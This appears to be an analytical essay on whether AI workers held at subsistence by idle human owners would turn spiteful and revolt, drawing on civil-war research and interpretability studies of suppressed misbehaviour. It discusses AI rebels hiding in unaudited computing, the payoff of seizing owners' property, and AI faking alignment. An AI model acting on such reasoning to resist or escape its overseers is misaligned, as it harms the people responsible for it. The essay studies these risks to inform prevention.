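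The target of an AI worker's spite would depend on which of these routes produced it. Commitment would direct it at whoever the worker bargains with, who might be an owner or another firm's agent. Rank would direct it at other AI agents. Imitation seems the most likely route to spite towards idle owners, because the worker would copy the targets of human grievances along with the habit of retaliating, and the idle rich are a very common target. Nobody can predict where faulty generalisation would direct it.

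Macé and colleagues suggest that developers could score agents by their absolute performance rather than by whether they beat one another, or give them some reward for benefiting others. Developers could also replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills. They could search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalise spiteful responses. Those who train on human demonstrations could tell the demonstrators how to behave towards rivals, and filter out examples of pointless retaliation. Most of these changes address rank and imitation. Scoring by absolute performance is probably the easiest to adopt, since a developer already has the scores.

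They have considerable doubts about the changes. They want agents to punish others sometimes, because an agent that never does is easy to exploit, but they know of no good test that distinguishes useful deterrence from a wish to hurt. They also want evidence that the changes would not make AI systems less competitive. They think an AI that shares human values might be offered worse deals if others learned that it was no longer vengeful, but they expect this effect to be small. Overall, they think the changes are moderately more likely to help than to harm.

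Reducing spite matters most if developers have already failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and in that case they may not be able to shape this goal either. If early habits harden into lasting goals, developers would have to predict which habits training will produce and what goals those habits will become. If they don't, the final goals depend on the scoring rule and on which solutions are easiest for a neural network to learn. A less competitive scoring rule might then help, unless the easiest solution is an AI that only pretends to share the developer's goals. Macé and colleagues are not confident that any of this will work, but think some changes may take little enough effort to be worth trying.

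### Whether training removes spite or only its expression

Breeding can remove a behaviour in one setting without removing it in another. Muir selected families of hens for living peacefully in a crowded cage, and the breeding reliably produced only that. When Craig and Muir also staged contests between pairs of birds outside the home cage, the selected hens fought as much as unselected ones, and the selected males were more aggressive and tended to dominate unselected males.

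In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues found something similar inside a small language model, GPT-2. They located components that made it produce abusive language, then trained the model to prefer polite text. The abuse largely stopped, but the components had hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and the researchers could bring the abuse back by making a few of them easier to activate. If training dealt with grievance in the same way, an AI worker could be polite to owners and still have the capacity to turn against them.

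A 2025 study by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggests how such a disposition might return. They trained models to give bad answers in one narrow area, and the models began to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. The training had strengthened a pattern of activity inside the models that was strongest on lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Suppressing the pattern made the models behave better, and further training on a few hundred good examples restored good behaviour. The ease of the change in both directions suggests that training was adjusting how often the models used a character they had already learned from human writing.

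An owner could use such methods to look for a dormant grievance that a staged test might miss, but would have to know which pattern to look for. Abuse and villainy are easy to recognise, whereas an AI worker's belief that ten people should not own everything may be hard to distinguish from the view of a moderate newspaper editorial.

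## Does resentment of an idle class lead to unrest?

Many moderate people think a few families own too much, but hardly any of them ever join an uprising. Hanson made a stronger claim in the title of his blog post "The Poor Don't Revolt". A commenter on Overcoming Bias quoted his view that capital or land seized by robots would be worth "only a modest fraction of total wealth", which raises the question of whether AI workers would gain much by revolting.

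Some of his readers agreed that the middle class leads most revolutions. One replied that better-off people tend to have the skills to organise, but that leaders in France, Cuba and Zimbabwe drew their following from the anger of the poor. Another noted that Otto von Bismarck began Germany's welfare state to head off a workers' revolt. If rich people sometimes pay to prevent a revolt, then counting revolts understates the effects of resentment.

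Hanson also discussed particular revolutions in a companion post on Overcoming Bias. According to readers there, he cited France, America and the Russian uprising of 1905. They objected that the American colonists sided with their local governments against a distant ruler, and that the Russian uprising was a single failed attempt. Hanson also mentioned rising inequality in France between 1830 and the 1860s, but France had a revolution in 1848 and a coup soon afterwards. One reader thought he was working backwards, and should have collected very unequal societies and counted how many had revolts. Researchers have done something close to this for civil wars.

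### Unequal countries and civil war

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2002) studied 161 countries from 1945 to 1999 and found 122 civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people. They measured income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. Inequality did not come close to predicting where wars began. They had inequality data for only 108 countries, and much of it was of poor quality, so they claimed only that there seemed to be no powerful relationship between inequality and civil war.

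Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, compared five-year periods between 1960 and 1999 that stayed peaceful with those in which a civil war began. The average Gini coefficient for income was 0.410 before the wars and 0.406 in the peaceful periods. Land was slightly more equally divided before the wars (a Gini of 0.631) than in the peaceful periods (0.641). When Collier and Hoeffler allowed for other causes, the estimated effects of both kinds of inequality were smaller than their margins of error.

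These results are less informative about AI workers than they seem. In the example economy, the workers are 99% of the population and receive 70% of the income, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.29. By this measure the economy is more equal than the average country in Collier and Hoeffler's data, because nearly everyone is equally poor. Even if a high Gini coefficient strongly predicted war, the owners would have had no warning from theirs.

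Poverty did predict war in both studies. Fearon and Laitin estimated that a country poorer than 90% of the others had a 17.7% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, while a country richer than 90% had less than a 1% chance. They argued that grievances are too common to explain why war breaks out in one place and not another. Rebels usually number in the hundreds or low thousands, and a government could defeat them fairly easily if it knew who and where they were, but poor states often lack this information. Rebels do best in mountains and in villages, where they can find out who has informed on them and take revenge.

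Outside help for a government also seemed to make civil war less likely. Before 1990, France was ready to send troops to protect friendly rulers in its former colonies south of the Sahara. Only two civil wars began in those 16 countries, compared with 16 in the region's other 25.

An AI rebel would need somebody's hardware and electricity, and using either leaves records. Computing that nobody audits would shelter it as mountains shelter human rebels. Fearon and Laitin's argument therefore suggests that owners' safety would depend more on how well they, or a government, tracked computing than on how many workers resented them.

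Collier and Hoeffler argued instead that poverty makes rebellion more likely because rebels are cheaper to recruit where they give up little income by fighting. During the Russian civil war, the Red and White armies together had four million desertions, and the desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter because peasant soldiers lost much more by being away at harvest time. An AI worker at subsistence would give up only 1 unit of income by joining a rebellion, but it needs that unit to keep running. Other workers have nothing to spare, so full-time rebels would need stolen computing or a rich patron. One owner's income could support about 43 rebels.

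Both studies counted only conflicts that killed at least 1,000 people. That leaves out strikes, riots and sabotage, which AI workers would probably find easier than a war.

### When rich and poor belong to different groups

The Gini coefficient also ignores who is rich. A country where every village has a few rich families can have the same coefficient as one where a single ethnic group owns nearly everything. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) argue in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* that researchers dismissed grievance too early because measures like the Gini miss political exclusion and economic gaps between groups.

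In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) measured wealth gaps between ethnic groups by combining maps of where the groups live with estimates of wealth in each area. They found that in highly unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fight more often than groups whose wealth is near the country's average. In the later book *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War*, Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug (2013) argue that people who share an identity find it easier to mobilise over such differences.

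In the scenario, wealth follows the line between humans and AI almost perfectly, which seems to make this the most worrying evidence for owners, but it is hard to apply. Average income in the example economy is about 1.41 units. A worker's income is 29% below that, and an owner's is about 30 times the average. Any group making up 99% of a population must be fairly close to its average. So by this comparison the owners are the extreme group, and the finding may be a better guide to their behavior than to the workers'. Collier and Hoeffler note that rich regions may rebel to avoid sharing their wealth. Owners who feared a seizure might similarly act first, by shutting down the lines of workers they trusted least.

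But poor majorities have often attacked rich minorities. Amy Chua's *World on Fire* (2003) collects cases, including the May 1998 riots in Indonesia, when crowds attacked the homes and shops of the Chinese minority during an economic collapse. Many of the victims were shopkeepers who worked long hours, so they were not attacked for being idle.

Whether people act also depends on how they understand the gap. In 2012, the psychologist Heather Smith and her colleagues reviewed decades of research on relative deprivation, the judgement that one is worse off than one ought to be, together with anger or resentment about it. They found that the links between deprivation and behaviour were often weak. The links were stronger when researchers had asked people whether they felt angry at an injustice instead of only whether they had less. They were also stronger when the kind of deprivation matched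 the behaviour. People who thought their group was badly treated were more likely to join a protest, while a sense of personal disadvantage better predicted what people did on their own.

By this account, an AI worker's envy of an owner would do little to cause a revolt unless the worker also thought that AI workers as a group were being wronged. But most of these studies relied on self-reports of feelings, and joining a protest may itself make people angrier.

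### What is taken and what is left

The political scientist James Scott argued in *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976) that peasants close to subsistence judge a landlord more by how much he leaves them than by how much he takes. Scott studied rebellions in Burma and Vietnam around 1930, when the price of rice collapsed and colonial taxes fixed in cash took a much larger share of each family's crop.

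Suppose a family needs 40 sacks of rice a year and harvests 100 in a good year and 70 in a bad one. A landlord who charges a fixed rent of 35 sacks leaves the family 65 in a good year but only 35 in a bad one, so it goes hungry. A landlord who takes 42% of every harvest leaves about 58 in a good year and 41 in a bad one. If good and bad years are equally common, the second landlord takes slightly more on average, but on Scott's account he is the one the family will tolerate.

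Most AI workers would owe a fixed rent, since the rent on a computer doesn't fall when there is less work. If Scott is right, workers would feel little anger at an owner whose income rose from 43 units to 60, as long as they could still pay for their hardware, but a small rise in the price of electricity could anger them a lot. Owners could cheaply reduce the risk of unrest by charging a share of each worker's pay instead of a fixed fee.

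The comparison with human unrest fails when workers run out of money, because a hungry family has weeks in which to march on the landlord's barn, whereas an AI worker that cannot pay for its computing stops running. Any unrest would have to come from AI workers that were still running and expected to be the next to stop.

Samuel Popkin, another political scientist, disagreed with Scott in *The Rational Peasant* (1979), which was also about Vietnam. He thought villagers calculated their own gains and losses, took risks to get ahead, and left protesting to others if they could. Village customs that looked like insurance for the poor often favoured richer households. Popkin credited successful movements to organisers who offered peasants immediate benefits, such as help against a local landlord, and who could be trusted with their contributions.

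AI workers who behaved like the peasants Popkin describes would not revolt over a rise in electricity prices unless an organiser had something to offer them, and the owners could offer more than most organisers. Workers who behaved like Scott's peasants would respond to the price rise itself. In both accounts, the size of the owner's fortune does not start a revolt.

Scott himself came to think that open revolt was rare. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) he described a Malaysian rice village where combine harvesters had taken over much of the poor families' work. The poor complained about the rich farmers' stinginess, worked slowly, and stole small amounts of grain, but they did not revolt. Lists of civil wars would leave out this kind of resistance, but it is a plausible way for AI workers with a grievance to behave, particularly in jobs whose output is hard to measure.

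### Privileges that outlast their purpose

Of all the groups in the history of revolutions, idle owners most resemble the French nobles before 1789. French peasants hated feudal dues, even though peasants in parts of Germany bore heavier ones. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that the French hated them so much because their nobles had stopped governing. A medieval lord had kept order, judged disputes and helped the poor in bad years, and people put up with his privileges as they put up with taxes today. By the eighteenth century, royal officials ran the countryside, but the nobles still had their dues, hunting rights and tax exemptions.

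Workers might accept an owner's income if the owner chooses which projects to fund and bears the losses when they fail. If AI managers did both, the owner would receive dividends without doing either. The prediction is uncomfortable because owners would have no function left in an economy where AI does everything better.

Tocqueville's explanation rests on comparing a few countries that differed in many other ways. French peasants also owned more land than most peasants elsewhere, which, as he noted, made the dues more irritating. The rural uprisings of 1789 came after a bad harvest, when bread was very expensive, which fits Scott's account just as well. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville gave a reason to expect less unrest. He thought the poor in old aristocratic societies got used to their poverty because they had no hope of escaping it. AI workers, who also have no hope of inheriting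 a fortune, might get used to living at subsistence in the same way.

He also thought that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform. Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen tested this in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), using records of peasant disturbances in nineteenth-century Russia. The tsar's 1861 reform freed the serfs on private estates but did not cover peasants on state land, so the researchers could compare how unrest changed in the two groups. Unrest rose sharply among the freed serfs. Local nobles had a large say in how the reform worked, and the serfs got less land than they had expected and had to pay for it.

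Owners who gave AI workers the right to own property could repeat this mistake by charging freed workers for their computers. Such a worker would be in much the same position as a serf who was freed but billed for the land, and its wages would be too low to pay off the debt. The Russian result doesn't show that reform is dangerous in general, since the freed serfs had good reason to be disappointed with the reform they got.

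### Who leads revolts

Peter Turchin, who looks for recurring patterns in the history of states, agrees with Hanson that poor people do not make revolutions by themselves. He notes that the number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them, and that the horses did not rebel because they have no social power. Human workers have some, but Turchin thinks their discontent leads to revolution only when "counter-elites", people who expected a place near the top and failed to get one, organise it.

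Turchin attributes revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011 largely to a surplus of educated young people, and he worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of law graduates' reported starting salaries were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower group had borrowed heavily to train for jobs in the upper one. Turchin expects AI to make their position worse.

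Similarly, the middle class led most of the democratic movements that replaced dictatorships between the 1970s and the early 1990s, while peasants and even industrial workers were fairly inactive, according to LSE Business Review (2017).

An economy of AI workers seems to have an enormous surplus of educated workers. One of Hanson's readers argued that nearly all ems would be over-educated and under-employed, because each could do more if it could afford more computing, and so would have a strong incentive to revolt. Another pointed out that ems copied from the finest minds would not have lived in poverty before, and asked whether Hanson expected a copy of himself to accept it quietly. This is a serious problem for the comparison between ems and the human poor, because copies of a few hundred exceptional people would remember having been near the top of society.

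Other AI workers would have no such memories. Turchin's failed lawyers are angry because they expected more, but a model that nobody promised a career has lost nothing. Unemployed AI workers also stop running, so they cannot spend years organizing. The closest match to Turchin's counter-elites in this scenario might be human lawyers and managers who lost their work to AI, have enough property to live on, and want their influence back. They would have time and money, though AI workers would be more numerous and more skilled.

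A revolt would also need a shared narrative. A reader of Turchin's post quoted the sociologist Jack Goldstone, whose work Turchin draws on, as saying that he had once understated the role of ideology. Goldstone now thinks that hardship stays scattered among many groups unless people share a narrative in which their rulers are unjust and change is possible. AI workers trained on human writing would already know several such narratives.

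### What workers would gain by seizing the property

Hanson also asked how much AI workers would get if the owners' income were shared out. In the example economy, the owners receive 30% of all income, and dividing it among the workers would raise each worker's income from 1 unit to 1.43. A reader who did a rough version of this calculation told Hanson that a gain of almost 50% per robot did not sound modest. An unsigned reply said that 30% was a modest fraction and that capital's share of income would probably shrink in an economy of ems.

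If a share $s$ of all income goes to property, workers receive $1-s$, and sharing out the property among them raises each worker's income by a fraction $s/(1-s)$. The gain is about 5% when property's share is 5%, 25% when it is 20%, and 67% when it is 40%.

Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to rise instead. They argue that advanced AI will let capital replace labour so easily that owners can keep adding capital without running short of workers. But they count AI systems as capital, so much of the capital income in their forecast would be AI workers' pay in this scenario. One of Hanson's readers asked whether ems are capital or labour, and how much workers could gain through unrest depends on the answer. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, left the question open by writing that almost all pay for tasks would go to robots "(or their owners)".

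Another reader wondered why ems would not revolt simply to free themselves or cancel their debts. At subsistence, freedom alone would bring them no extra money. To live better, they would have to take the land and machines as well.

A fight would also destroy some of what the workers were fighting over. In the basic model of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the poor gain from a revolution only if the share of income that the rich hold is larger than the share of the economy that the revolution destroys. With $s = 0.3$, a seizure that permanently destroyed 10% of income would leave each worker with 1.29 units, and one that destroyed 30% would leave its income unchanged. If a worker cared only about its income and would be shut down if the revolt failed, it would join a revolt that destroyed nothing only if the chance of success were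 above 70%, and one that destroyed 10% only if the chance were above 78%.

Caplan gave reasons to think the losses would be large. He was replying on Econlib (2011) to the writer Matthew Yglesias, who had suggested that humans could easily share what robots produce. Caplan expected the owners, or their "robot stewards", to resist as capitalists always have. They would invest less, spend more, move their wealth abroad and use their robots to beat the system. The worst outcome he described was civil war. Caplan was thinking of poorer humans taking the property. If AI workers tried to take it, the stewards would be AI workers too, earning 1 unit to protect an owner's 43, and it is hard to know which side they would choose.

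Suppose the seizure succeeded and destroyed nothing. Each worker now has 1.43 units and needs only 1 to run, so making copies is worthwhile again. If each new copy also gets an equal share of the property income, the gain shrinks as the population grows. Total income rises only as the 0.7 power of the number of workers, so income per worker falls as the number rises:

| Workers | Pay for work | Share of property income | Total per worker |
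|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| 1,500 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 3,283 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Everyone is back at 1 unit when there are about 3.3 times as many workers as before, which would take about four months if the population grew by 1% a day. The end point is almost the same with a smaller property share. If the share were 5%, workers would gain 5% at first and be back at subsistence when the population reached about 2.8 times its old size.

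The gain would last only if the workers limited copying, which would require an authority to enforce the limit. Workers with such an authority could have used it earlier to stop copying at 500 workers, and each would then have earned 1.23 units without taking anything from anyone.

The original 1,000 workers could instead keep the property and give new copies no share. A new copy would then earn only its running cost, so nobody would profit by making one. But a worker with 0.43 units to spare could support copies that earned slightly less than they cost to run. The lines that did this would grow and push down everyone's pay. If nearly all lines did so, the population would again approach 3,283. By then, a worker that had kept its share and made no copies would receive about 0.99 units from property, almost enough to cover its running cost without working.
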